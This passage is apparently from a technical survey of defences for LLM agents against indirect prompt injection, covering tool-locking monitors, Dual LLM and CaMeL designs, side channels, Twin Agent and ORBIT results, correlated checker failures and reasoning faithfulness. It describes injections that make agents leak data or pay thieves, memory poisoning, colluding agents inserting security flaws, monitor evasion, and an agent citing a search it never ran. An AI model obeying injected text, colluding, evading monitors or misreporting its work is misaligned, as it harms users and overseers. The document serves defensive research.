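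Suppose an agent has to read an email and a secret, and the designer can choose when to lock its sending tool. If the agent reads the email, then the secret, and then locks the tool, instructions injected through the email can make it send the secret before the lock. If it locks the tool after reading the email but before reading the secret, this secret is safe, but the injected instructions can still make it send any private data already in its memory before the lock. Only locking the tool before reading the email prevents both leaks.

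A complete fence stops the invoice assistant from paying bills, because the monitor revokes the payment tool when the assistant opens the bill. If the designer leaves the tool available, the theorem no longer covers injections that call it. Relative security doesn't measure the loss of usefulness, because the reference agent runs under the same monitor and can't pay either. Even a monitor that denied every call would satisfy relative security. The fence suits a summariser, which needs no tools after it has read the email. For an invoice assistant, the fence can block forwarding and web access, but payments need another defence.

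One option is to let the plan use a tool after reading hostile text if the user approves. Dongol finds that the protection this gives depends heavily on what the user approves. If Alice approves the next use of the sending tool, an injected message can use up that approval, so private data is sent and her own reply isn't. If she approves the exact text, an injected message can be sent only if it is identical to hers. The invoice assistant should likewise ask the user to approve a particular account and amount, though the user must still notice if the account number is wrong.

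An assistant that handles many emails has to get its tools back between them. If it gets them back while an old email is still in the model's context, that email can cause a new leak. The safe method is to start a new session for each email, provided that nothing carries over from earlier ones. Dongol models a reported attack on ChatGPT in which a web page caused the system to store an instruction in its long-term memory, which then loaded into every later conversation. The fence failed because it treated the memory as trusted, and it worked once it also counted loading the memory as an untrusted read.

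### What the proofs assume and exclude

The fence theorem depends on conditions that ordinary software has to meet. A trusted interpreter must run the plan, so that the model can't skip or change steps. Every tool call and every untrusted read must pass through the monitor, and a refusal must have no effect that the attacker can see. The attacker must not be able to write to any source that the plan trusts, so a calendar that accepts invitations from strangers can't be a trusted source.

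The theorem also assumes that each obeyed instruction produces a single call and that the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, so the timing of its actions can't depend on a secret or on the monitor's response. The fence can fail when the injected instruction is a whole program. In one example, the plan sends an email's text back to its author, and the injected program replaces that text with a secret. The plan's own message then leaks the secret, even if other tools are revoked. Discarding whatever the injected program writes fixes this, as long as the fence also blocks the program's calls and reads.

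For the invoice assistant, the most important attack the proofs leave out is hijacking without a leak. A payment to the thief's account may reveal nothing private, so the proofs don't cover the false account number, even though it is a successful attack. Dongol also leaves out multi-agent systems, mistakes in the plan, and tools whose reply depends on the request, such as a search engine that the attacker runs. The proofs also don't cover agents in which the model chooses every call, because these have no fixed plan for a reference agent to follow.

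Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified the theorems. The 25 agents in the study are small abstract models rather than working products. The results are very reliable for these models, but their reliability for a real assistant depends on how closely the models match it.

### Two models, with and without labels

In the Dual LLM pattern, an injection can still corrupt the quarantined model's answers. In Dongol's version without provenance labels, the plan reads Alice's private notes and a stranger's email, asks the quarantined model to write a reply from both, and sends the reply to the stranger. The model would normally use only the email, but if hijacked, it copies the notes into the reply. The notes then reach the stranger even though the privileged model has read nothing hostile and every component has followed the plan.

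The quarantined model could leak the notes only because the plan included them in its input. The model didn't need them to write an honest reply, so a designer could leave them out. Context separation requires keeping private data away from the model that reads hostile text, as well as keeping hostile text away from the planner.

Dongol's labelled version marks the notes as private, along with any answer the quarantined model produces with the notes in its input. The monitor blocks private values from being sent to the stranger. This agent is relatively secure whatever the quarantined model does, but only because it never sends a reply. The monitor can't distinguish a corrupted reply from an uncorrupted one, since both have the same label.

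The labels also fail to prevent a subtler leak, because they track the data being sent but not the decision that selected it. Suppose the plan asks the quarantined model a question about the notes and the email, then sends the stranger a 1 or a 0 depending on the answer. Both digits are part of the plan, so they have public labels and the monitor allows either. A hijacked model can choose its answer based on what the notes contain, and the stranger then learns a private fact from the digit.

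These labels correspond to CaMeL's normal mode. CaMeL also has a strict mode, which labels a value by the conditions that led to it as well as by its sources. Strict mode is meant to close this channel, but Dongol leaves the question of whether it does to future work.

### Side channels

Even when every message passes the checks, the system's visible behaviour may reveal private data that no message contains. Such a route is called a *side channel*. In CaMeL and similar designs, the behaviour might be which action the system takes, how many requests a server receives, how long a step takes, or whether a plan stops early.

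Errors are one way private information can leak, which is part of the reason *Operationalizing CaMeL* objects to Python as a language for plans. If a private value triggers an error that ends the plan, anyone waiting for the final step can infer something about the value when that step doesn't happen. The paper proposes a replacement language that would allow only loops with a fixed limit and simple, explicit conditions, which would make such leaks easier to find.

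Refusals can also leak information. An error message that names a tool the monitor refused may reveal one of the user's private settings. Showing the full refused request is worse, because it may contain the secret the monitor was protecting. Restricting web access to a single approved address still leaves a channel open, since whether a request is sent can itself carry information.

Timing also affects approvals. When Alice approves an exact message, an injected copy of that message may go out slightly earlier than the planned one. An observer who can time the messages may learn from this whether a private value equals the approved text, but one who sees only the messages learns nothing. Dongol therefore rates this design as secure unless the observer can time messages.

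Most of these channels carry little information per run, and some need an observer in an unusual position. They matter most when the attacker can repeat the attack many times or wants only one small fact.

### How much a message can carry

Limiting the size of messages between components restricts every kind of influence, including influence on judgements. A message with n possible values can carry at most log₂ n bits, however long or cleverly written a hostile email is.

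The limits for free text are based on an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, so each character carries up to log₂ 27 ≈ 4.75 bits.

| Message | Maximum information |
|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 bit |
| One of eight options | 3 bits |
| Eight-digit account number | about 27 bits |
| 100 characters of free text | about 475 bits |
| 200 characters of free text | about 951 bits |

These are upper bounds on the attacker's influence, because ordinary English carries much less information per character and the next component may ignore some of what it receives. Including punctuation, digits and capital letters would raise the bounds.

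The number of bits an attacker can pass is a poor measure of the harm they can do. One bit can decide whether a £12,500 bill is paid or held. A thief's account number takes about 27 bits, so it can fit through a channel too narrow for a persuasive sentence. Small messages also add up. A reader that answers one yes-or-no question about each of a thousand emails can pass on up to a thousand bits, and a planner that can keep asking follow-up questions gives an attacker more chances to steer it.

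The main advantage of a narrow message is that a tester can try every value, such as all eight combinations of the matcher's three yes-or-no answers. The attack is tolerable if all eight outcomes are, but if one of them empties the bank account, cutting the eight options to two helps only if it removes that one.

### Twin Agent's short hints

A coding assistant needs more than a yes or no, because it has to fix a bug that a stranger has described, and nobody can list the possible bugs in advance. In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) tried to find a message that carries enough information for such work but too little for an attack. Their Explore Agent reads the untrusted content but can't take privileged actions. The Safe Agent can take those actions, but it never reads the content and receives only short hints about what to do next.

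The Explore Agent sees what the Safe Agent has done so far, so each hint only has to cover what the Safe Agent needs for its next step, not the whole bug report. Ordinary code limits each hint to 100 characters in the coding tests and 200 in AgentDojo. A detector, itself a prompted language model, then checks the hint for signs of injection.

The results against fixed attacks are good. The researchers took 60 tasks in finance and customer management from DecodingTrust-Agent, another benchmark of tool use.

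| Test and model | System | Tasks completed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (GPT-5.2) | Undefended | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| | Two agents, no communication | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | Undefended | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent (GPT-5.2) | Undefended | 95.0% | 10.0% |
| | Twin Agent | 95.0% | 3.3% |

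The comparisons somewhat favour Twin Agent. In the system without communication, an agent has to fix a bug it knows nothing about, so the score of zero isn't surprising. CaMeL had only three attempts at each plan instead of its usual ten, and Hu and colleagues note that its designers reported about 35 percent. On AgentDojo, Twin Agent's score on the messaging tasks fell from 90.5 to 66.7 percent, but gains on other tasks offset this drop in the average.

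Hu and colleagues also attacked the coding version with knowledge of its design. They used an automated search to find hints that might mislead the Safe Agent, then planted text in the bug reports to make the Explore Agent pass them on. As they expected, the Explore Agent passed them on every time when tested alone. None of the hints made the Safe Agent take the harmful action in a single step, but over whole tasks the attack succeeded in 11 of 232 cases, or 4.7 percent. When they reran those 11 cases five times each, the attack never succeeded. This suggests that success was partly luck, so an attacker who can keep trying could still succeed.

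The gap between single steps and whole tasks may arise because hints accumulate. The limit applies to each hint separately, so 50 hints of 100 characters can total 5,000 characters. In the researchers' tests, longer hints improved task completion but made attacks more likely to succeed. At limits of 50 and 100 characters, the system cost about twice as much to run as the undefended agent.

Twin Agent relaxes the strict Dual LLM pattern by letting the agent with tools read free text that an attacker may have written. Its safety depends on a claim about model robustness, that short injections rarely work on the strongest models. This may not hold for weaker models or better attacks, and Hu and colleagues say they offer no formal guarantee.

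The coding attacks tried to make the agent write a secret code to a file or delete a file. A false bug report that led the Safe Agent to make a bad repair would not have counted as a successful attack. The coding results are therefore evidence about control influence, but provide little evidence about data influence. A 100-character hint is long enough to contain a wrong diagnosis or a wrong account number.

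### A privileged model that reads summaries

A looser and simpler design has the quarantined model summarise everything for the privileged model. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues followed up their work on the thirteen arrangements with *ORBIT* (2026), which compared this design with three other defences in multi-agent systems. The quarantined model must describe instructions in neutral language without following them, and flag anything suspicious. *ORBIT* calls this a Dual LLM defence, although it breaks Willison's rule against showing the privileged model such a summary.

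The table gives the attack success rate in percent. The monitor judges each action separately, while the guardian also sees the agent's history.

| Defence | Browser misuse | One compromised coding agent | Two colluding coding agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 72 | 30 |
| Warning in the prompt | 7 | 64 | 40 |
| Monitor | 10 | 12 | 30 |
| Guardian | 9 | 12 | 34 |
| Dual LLM with summaries | 9 | 48 | 24 |

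Isolation may not have caused the clear drop from 36 to 9 percent on browser misuse. In these tests the user makes the harmful request, and it reaches the privileged model without passing through the quarantined one. Perhaps the summaries leave out details that the task needs, or their warnings make the privileged model more cautious. A simple warning in the prompt worked about as well, which fits the second explanation.

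In the compromised-agent test, one agent has secret orders to insert a security flaw while fixing a bug. Those orders are in its own prompt, so filtering what its tools return can't remove them. Hagag and colleagues don't mark the drop from 72 to 48 percent as significant, and the 95 percent intervals overlap (58 to 83 and 35 to 62). The monitor did much better because it checks what the agent does, regardless of where the agent's orders come from.

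No defence measurably reduced the success rate of collusion, in which two agents each make a change that looks harmless and the flaw exists only when the changes are combined. Dividing the work makes this attack possible if attackers control more than one component, and a check that examines one action at a time is unlikely to find the flaw.

The summaries also reduced benign task success by 9.2 percentage points (95 percent interval 4.5 to 14.0) on tasks in which several agents fixed different bugs in the same code. Hagag and colleagues attribute this to information lost in summarising, which occurs whether or not anyone is attacking. Twin Agent showed no such drop in its coding test, perhaps partly because its Safe Agent could read the code directly. That design treats the code as trusted, so an instruction hidden in a source file would reach the Safe Agent without passing through a hint.

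ORBIT can test indirect prompt injection, but these comparisons covered only misuse, compromised agents and collusion, and they used fixed attacks. They show that this kind of summarising is not a general defence for a multi-agent system, but they don't measure how well it stops a hostile email, the attack the Dual LLM pattern was designed for.

Separation stops only some adversarial influence. When ordinary code fixes the plan and controls every tool call, untrusted content can't add an action, and this protection doesn't depend on the model's judgement. That content can still supply false values and bias decisions within the plan. Labels and narrow messages can restrict this influence, but they can't remove it while the task depends on what the content says.

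## Do separate components fail independently?

Since no boundary stops every kind of influence, designers add checks. If the invoice assistant's assessor wrongly approves a bill, its checker may still reject it, and a mail filter might have caught the email earlier. Engineers call this *defence in depth*. An attack gets through only if every check misses it, so adding a check helps only if it catches attacks that the others miss. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which all protections have a one in ten billion chance of failing at once, but only if they fail independently.

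### Three checks that each miss a tenth

Take three checks that each miss 10 percent of attacks. If their misses are independent, the share of attacks that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1 percent. Now let the three checks run on the same backbone, and let 8 percent of attacks fool that backbone in every role. Each check still misses 10 percent overall, so it must miss about 2.2 percent of the other attacks. If these remaining misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is

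0.08 + 0.92 × 0.022³ ≈ 0.08

or 8 percent, which is 80 times as many. Testing each check on its own would not reveal the difference, because the miss rate is 10 percent in both cases. Adding a fourth or fifth check on the same backbone would still let 8 percent through, and an attacker who finds one of these attacks can use it again.

False alarms, by contrast, become more common with each added check, because any one check can stop a legitimate payment. If each check wrongly stops 5 percent of legitimate payments, three independent checks together stop about 14 percent. Independence therefore improves security but also blocks more ordinary work.

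Even checks that have nothing in common can miss the same attacks, because some attacks are harder to catch than others. Imagine two unrelated checks that each miss 2 percent of ordinary attacks but 82 percent of the best-crafted tenth. Each misses 10 percent on average, but together they miss 6.8 percent, not 1 percent. In general, if θ is the chance that a check of this kind misses a particular attack, then

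P(both miss) = mean(θ²) = mean(θ)² + variance(θ)

Multiplying the average miss rates gives only the first term, so it is correct only if all attacks are equally hard to catch.

Software engineers encountered this problem with *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write the same program and the versions vote on each output. In 1986 Knight and Leveson reported that programs by 27 programmers at two universities failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They ran 48 programs on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of these failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification that all the agents received.

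Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three, and about two-thirds of the possible groups of three never failed. Components can therefore be worth combining even when their failures are correlated. But Ron and colleagues drew their inputs at random, whereas an attacker would look for inputs on which the programs fail together.

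### Do language models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, which is a reason to vary the underlying models in a pipeline. But more accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

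This measure counts how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. It doesn't translate directly to a chain of checks, because the protection from a chain depends on how often both are wrong. If two checkers can only accept or reject, their answers always match when both are wrong.

Kim and colleagues also used models to grade one another, which is closer to what a checker does. A grader tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct when it would have made the same mistake. The effect was larger for models from the grader's own company. A checker could approve an assessor's mistake in the same way, even without an attacker.

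*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how often every model on a panel is wrong about the same item. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. All nine disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators on 51 pairs. If the models' errors were independent, fewer than one such pair would be expected.

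Kohli converts the correlation into an effective number of votes,

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel is worth 2.18 independent votes. As k grows, n approaches 1/φ, or about 2.6, so adding similar judges would never bring the panel to three. A majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single judge 71.8 percent.

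These cases were not attacks, and many were sentences that people also disagree about, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings. Kohli estimates, however, that difficulty explains only a small part of the panel's shortfall. The formula also describes voting, while in a security chain any check can usually veto an action, so the more relevant figure is the 5.1 percent of cases in which no judge was right.

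### Attacks that fool more than one backbone

Transfer studies test whether text that hijacks one model also hijacks another. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran the same 630 attacks on six models working as web agents. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked a planted link or button. The attacks succeeded 80 times against GPT-5 (12.7 percent) and 128 times against Claude Sonnet 3.7 (20.3 percent).

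If these failures had been independent, about 2.6 percent of the attacks would have beaten both models. But 90 percent of the attacks that beat GPT-5 also beat Claude, so 72 of the 630 attacks (11.4 percent) beat both. A system that an attacker could hijack only by fooling both models would have been only slightly safer than GPT-5 alone.

The models were performing tasks rather than checking each other's work, and both are now old. The attacks also differed greatly in difficulty. Of the 80 that succeeded against GPT-5, 77 used a button, so part of the overlap probably reflects how easily agents click buttons. Still, a designer who chose these two models because they came from different companies would have gained very little protection against these attacks.

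Whether an attack transfers to other models also depends on which model it beat first. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, reran 2,679 successful attacks from the Gray Swan competition. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded against each of the other models 44 to 81 percent of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, beat Opus 4.5. So pairing a strong model with a weak one stops most attacks that beat the weak one, but adds much less protection against attacks that beat the strong one.

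Chance explains part of the apparent benefit of a different backbone, which by the 44 to 81 percent range would stop between a fifth and half of the attacks. Many attacks also failed when Dziemian and colleagues reran them on the model they had originally beaten, though at least half of those that had beaten the Claude and GPT models succeeded again. Switching models may have stopped only slightly more of the best attacks than rerunning the same model did.

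Running every role on the same model is probably worse. *PlanFlip* (Wang, 2026) reports that when a planner, an executor and a critic share a model, the critic often describes an attacker's changes to the plan as consistent with the user's goal. However, the study's attack success rate counts only attacks that the critic flags, so an attack that fools the critic is not counted as a success.

Using different backbones helps, but much less than multiplying their miss rates would suggest. It helps most when the models have different weaknesses, which a designer can check by counting the attacks that both miss. Checking whether the models come from different suppliers is a poor substitute for this count.

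### Trust inherited between stages

Components can also fail together when later ones accept the output of earlier ones without checking it independently, which *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) calls *trust inheritance*. In the divided invoice assistant, the assessor and the checker both rely on the matcher's message. If a hostile email leads the extractor to copy an order number that belongs to a different purchase, the matcher may look up the wrong record. The assessor and the checker could then reason correctly from that wrong record and approve the payment. Giving them different backbones wouldn't help, because neither of them made the mistake.

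Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, studied how far such errors spread. They first examined records of 147 runs without an attack and found that agents already passed on unsupported claims. In one run, an agent cited findings from a search it had never carried out.

They then built a pipeline with ten agents in five layers, ran it on GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5, and attacked it at four points. An orchestrator assigns the task, a planner divides it, and two researchers, an analyst and a coder do the work. A reviewer and a critic evaluate the results, a summariser writes the answer, and a validator gives it a final check. The ranges in the table cover the three models.

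| Where the attack enters | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved content | The hostile content passes between agents at least twice without being flagged | 61–72% |
| False plans or review verdicts | The orchestrator accepts them without verification | 79–83% |
| The planner | Compliance with the original plan falls below half | 81–86% |
| Impostor agents | Later agents accept and forward their output | 76–78% |

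Bappy and colleagues call retrieved content the most effective entry point, although attacks through it have the lowest success rates in their results. The rates aren't strictly comparable, because each type of attack has its own test of success. Retrieved content did reduce the accuracy of the final answers the most. It is also the easiest entry point for an outsider, who needs only a web page to plant it, whereas adding an impostor agent requires access to the pipeline.

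The later stages rarely repaired the damage. The recovery rate was highest for impostor agents, at 22 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and stayed below 10 percent with every underlying model when the attack came through retrieved content or the planner. Hostile retrieved content typically passed between agents four to six times. Attacks on the planner made the pipeline treat the task as finished, so the later agents that might have caught the error never ran.

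The low recovery rates are good evidence that adding reviewers doesn't guarantee correction. The study's broader claim, that vulnerability depends on the architecture and not on the model, has less support. The equation used to argue for it assumes the conclusion, because it defines an attack as successful whenever a required check on a message fails and then treats the probability of that failure as unaffected by the model. The experiment did find smaller differences between models than between types of attack, but the differences between attacks partly reflect different definitions of success. The reported numbers are also inconsistent, since 20 tasks with three versions of each attack would give 720 runs, not 1,080.

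### A validator that has already failed

If reviewers fail because they trust earlier components, a designer can add a check that doesn't rely on any of them. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, using a pipeline of four components. A supervisor written in ordinary code calls the other three in a fixed order. A researcher collects information, a validator approves or rejects the task, and an executor carries out approved actions on a store of email records. The researcher and the validator run on the same Gemma model.

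Before acting, the executor can require both a signed approval, which is a single-use token tied to the task, and a policy check in ordinary code. The policy check acts as a reference monitor, independently determining whether the action is allowed on the records concerned. The tests used 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, and each task was run with three random seeds.

The main attack replaced the validator with a routine that approves everything and holds the key for signing approvals. The executor carried out all of the unsafe actions when neither protection was in place and none when both were, even though the compromised validator kept approving them.

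Safin and colleagues tested each protection separately, using a single seed. Signed approvals alone did nothing against an attacker who held the key, while the policy check alone stopped every unsafe action. A signature proves that someone with the key approved an action, not that the action is permitted. Signatures could still stop an attacker without the key, but the study didn't test this.

The researchers built the validator's compromise into the test, so the fall from 100 percent to zero doesn't measure how often an attacker could take over a real validator. The main policy also used the same labels that the researchers used to score the results. A second, hand-written policy gave the same protection without access to those labels, but the same group wrote it. The experiment is best seen as a demonstration that correct code can contain the damage from a component that has failed completely,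 not as an estimate of how often people will write a correct policy.

Another attack placed a fake approval in a retrieved document. It caused no unsafe action even without the policy check, so the result is not evidence that the check stops such attacks. The fake approval made the validator more likely to reject tasks, and it rejected 59 percent of legitimate ones without the protections and 49 percent with them. The researchers attribute this difference to variation in the validator's judgements, since the protections can only block actions and can't make the validator approve more.

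They then added an observer, another call to the same model, to remove fake approvals before the validator read them. The share of legitimate tasks that the pipeline blocked fell from 49 to 7 percent. But the validator, which had previously approved no unsafe tasks under this attack, now approved 4.2 percent of them (about three of 72). The policy check stopped these as well, and they are the study's clearest examples of the check catching a model's own mistakes.

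### Another opinion or a limit on authority

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured whether ordinary code and models miss the same actions. The test set had 1,119 proposed agent actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. A layer of 174 fixed rules searched the text of each action for dangerous patterns, and four language models judged the same actions. The table compares a pair of models with a combination of the rules and one model.

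| Pair | Missed by each alone | Predicted if independent | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The rules performed worse than the second model on their own but were much more useful when combined with a model. When Yang counted a referral to a human as a miss, misses were significantly correlated in all six pairs of models but in none of the four pairings of the rules with a model. By the same count, across the four possible groups of three models, adding the rules caught a total of 86 dangerous actions that the models had missed, while adding the fourth model caught 22. If a referral counts as a catch, the advantage shrinks to 31 against 21.

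A component's own accuracy was a poor guide to what it added. Extra rules for cloud services reduced the rule layer's misses by a fifth, but caught nothing that a group of three models had missed. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) similarly argues that Kohli's effective number of votes, being an average, can hide the value of a non-model check that matters in only a few cases.

Yang's result is limited because no attacker adapted to the defences and the rule layer's developers had tuned it on some of the test actions. On a set of actions from outside the rules' usual domain, the rules missed 52.9 percent of those that should have been blocked, and pairs that included the rules fell about midway between complete dependence and independence. Yang also can't say how much of the correlation between models comes from shared weaknesses and how much from actions that are hard to judge.

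These rules are still a form of detection, since they search for signs of danger and let unfamiliar actions through. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches. Safin and colleagues' hand-written policy is also ordinary code, but it lists the permitted actions and records and refuses everything else. Unlike the rules, it limits what a compromised model can do, and an unfamiliar action causes an unnecessary refusal instead of a breach.

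A second model's approval doesn't reliably limit what an attacker can do. If an invoice assistant asks another model whether a bill looks genuine, the same persuasive email may mislead both models, and the second model's approval then releases the payment. Code that checks the account number against the supplier records blocks a payment to the thief's account even if every model approves it.

This limit has weaknesses too. A policy that accepts the wrong account will accept it every time, while a model might catch the error on the second attempt. The limit is also no longer independent if a model writes the policy after reading the email, or if the attacker can edit the supplier records. And it can't catch a bill from a real supplier for goods that never arrived, which a model with the delivery notes might. The second model is therefore still useful, but multiplying its miss rate by the first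 model's isn't a sound way to estimate the risk.

Separating components does not by itself make their failures independent. Language models that check each other miss many of the same attacks, and building them on different backbones reduces this overlap without removing it. Limits on what the models are allowed to do come closer to independence when ordinary code enforces them using rules and records that neither the attacker nor the models can change.

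## Is a partitioned pipeline easier to interpret?

Advocates of single-purpose components expect a divided pipeline to make it easier to find out why a bad payment got past every check, because its parts communicate through messages an auditor can inspect. That expectation combines three claims: people can read the messages, the messages show what actually determined the result, and an auditor can trace a fault to the component that caused it.

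One of these claims can be true while another is false. "Hold, because the amounts differ" is readable even if the assessor actually held the payment because the supplier was unfamiliar. An investigator might also trace an error to the extractor without learning why the extractor made it.

### Short messages and long logs

How readable the messages are depends on the designer. In the finely divided invoice assistant, one payment produces about half a dozen short messages with named fields, and an auditor can read them all in a minute.

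Most multi-agent systems produce much longer records because their agents exchange free text. For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected runs of seven open-source systems, and six experts studied about 150 of the logs closely. The logs averaged more than 15,000 lines each, and the work took each expert over 20 hours. Three annotators then spent about ten more hours resolving disagreements over 15 logs. Being able to read every line didn't make it obvious what had gone wrong.

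A log can also omit what an investigator most needs. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) criticises benchmarks for finding faults because they record only what the agents wrote, without the inputs and context that developers use in debugging. If an assessor writes "pay", an auditor can learn little from it without seeing which values the assessor received.

Context separation makes interpretation easier because the code that assembles each component's input can save an exact copy, which is short if the component reads little. Developers can also save the input of a single agent that does the whole task, but it grows with every step. By the time the agent pays a bill, its context may hold all the results of its inbox search, and any part of that context could have affected the decision to pay.

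### Does the stated reasoning determine the answer?

Researchers call a model's stated reasoning *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its answer. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested whether splitting up a question makes the reasoning more faithful. They used one Anthropic model, built on the same base as Claude 1.3, and 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four datasets.

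They compared three ways of prompting the model. With *chain of thought*, the model reasons step by step and then answers. With *chain-of-thought decomposition*, it writes simpler subquestions and answers them, all in one context. With *factored decomposition*, one call writes the subquestions, separate calls answer them without being given the original question, and a final call combines the answers. For example, to decide whether The Shins formed before Paramore, the model writes subquestions about when each band formed, answers them, and compares the dates.

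Nobody can observe a model's true reasoning directly, so the researchers used indirect tests. They cut the reasoning short to see how much of it the model needed to settle on its final answer. They also had the model insert a mistake into one step, regenerated the later steps, and checked whether the final answer changed. If the answer stayed the same, the model had probably not relied on that reasoning. Another test added a wrong suggestion from the user, such as "I think the correct answer is B". The researchers never saw the model mention the suggestion, so they could take a fall in accuracy as a sign of unfaithful reasoning.

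| Measure | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Reliance on the full reasoning (higher is more) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost to a wrong suggestion | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Factored decomposition did best on every test of faithfulness but was the least accurate of the three reasoning methods. The model scored 79.7 percent when its prompt contained worked examples and it wrote out no reasoning. Chain of thought added 6.3 points to that score and factored decomposition added 2.1, a gain two-thirds smaller. Some of the loss may come from badly written subquestions. The model sometimes asked one that nobody could answer without the missing context, then repeated it.

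For pipeline designers, the most useful comparison is between the two decomposition methods, because both use subquestions but only one answers them in separate contexts. Using subquestions in a single context made the model much more sensitive to inserted mistakes, but it also made the wrong suggestion more harmful. Separate contexts reduced that harm by more than two-thirds. This suggests that designers who want to limit hidden influence have to control what each call reads, because organising the reasoning into steps isn't enough.

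Even factored decomposition lost 9.2 points to the suggestion. The call that writes the subquestions and the call that combines the answers both see the original question, so the suggestion could have influenced either one. The evidence on bias comes mostly from this one test. In another test, where the correct answer to every worked example was A, none of the three methods lost more than 2.8 points.

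The model in this study predates models trained to reason at length before answering, and the researchers were unsure how further training would change the trade-off. The results are therefore not a reliable guide to the gains or losses from a current model. The tests also used ordinary questions with a mistaken user, so they measured one kind of unacknowledged influence but not resistance to hostile email.

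### What a strict boundary can guarantee

A pipeline can be stricter than factored decomposition by never showing the original material to the component that makes the decision. Suppose the assessor receives only the matcher's message m, never the email x, and returns a decision d. Then

P(d | m, x) = P(d | m)

Once the auditor knows the message, also knowing the email doesn't help them predict the decision. This holds however the assessor's model works, as long as code controls the model's input and the model keeps no memory of earlier emails. The auditor can therefore rule out the supplier's friendly tone as a direct influence on the assessor, which would be very hard with a single agent that had read the email.

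The guarantee doesn't show how the assessor used the message. If the message contains an amount, a due date and an account check, the decision might depend on all three or on only one. The assessor's stated reason is another output of the same model and may be wrong. The equation also doesn't explain how the extractor produced the message from the email. The extractor still reads the whole email and might misread the amount for reasons that no field records. The boundary makes the assessor easier to audit, but the extractor is still as hard to explain as any other model.

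### What a provenance label leaves out

In CaMeL and similar systems, an auditor can also consult provenance labels, which reliably record where a value came from but not why the model produced it.

When the assistant ranks three suppliers' quotes, one of which contains a sentence of irrelevant praise, the quarantined model reads all three and returns a winner. The interpreter then labels the winner's name as derived from all three quotes. The label would be the same if the model had compared prices, been influenced by the praise, or ignored two of the quotes, because the interpreter tracks only the model's inputs and outputs, not the computation in between.

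An investigator can test whether the praise mattered by deleting it and running the ranking again. Models often give different answers to the same input, so this takes several runs with the praise and several without it. Two sentences of praise might each be enough to change the ranking, in which case deleting only one would have no effect. A quote with 20 sentences has more than a million possible sets of sentences to delete (2²⁰ − 1), which is too many to test.

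Dividing the pipeline makes such experiments easier to run. If the system has saved the ranking model's input, the investigator can rerun that one call without searching the inbox or placing another order. The label narrows down which documents to test, and the reruns give evidence about which words had an effect.

### Messages that omit or disguise influence

A message can be accurate and still omit the most important influence, as when the model's output left out the user's suggestion. Making the assessor pick a reason from a fixed list can make this worse, because it must choose something even if the true cause isn't listed, and "due date unclear" may look plausible.

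Messages can also make weak evidence look strong. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a sequential pipeline whose later stages gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier stages' evidence had any substance. A reader who followed only the final stages would have seen an orderly argument. Bappy and colleagues' agent left a similarly misleading record when it cited a search it had never run, though a log of its tool calls would have exposed this.

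A message may carry information that its reader doesn't notice. For example, if the extractor can write a date in either of two formats, its choice of format could convey one bit to a later model while the date remains correct. Ordinary code can remove this channel by converting every date to one format. Free text has far more equivalent wordings, and no simple program can convert them all to a standard form without risking a change in meaning.

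### Finding the component at fault

Researchers who study *failure attribution* try to identify the agent and step where a failed run first went wrong. This is harder than spotting the first visible problem. If the extractor adds a zero to a bill, the error may become obvious only when the bank rejects the payment several steps later.

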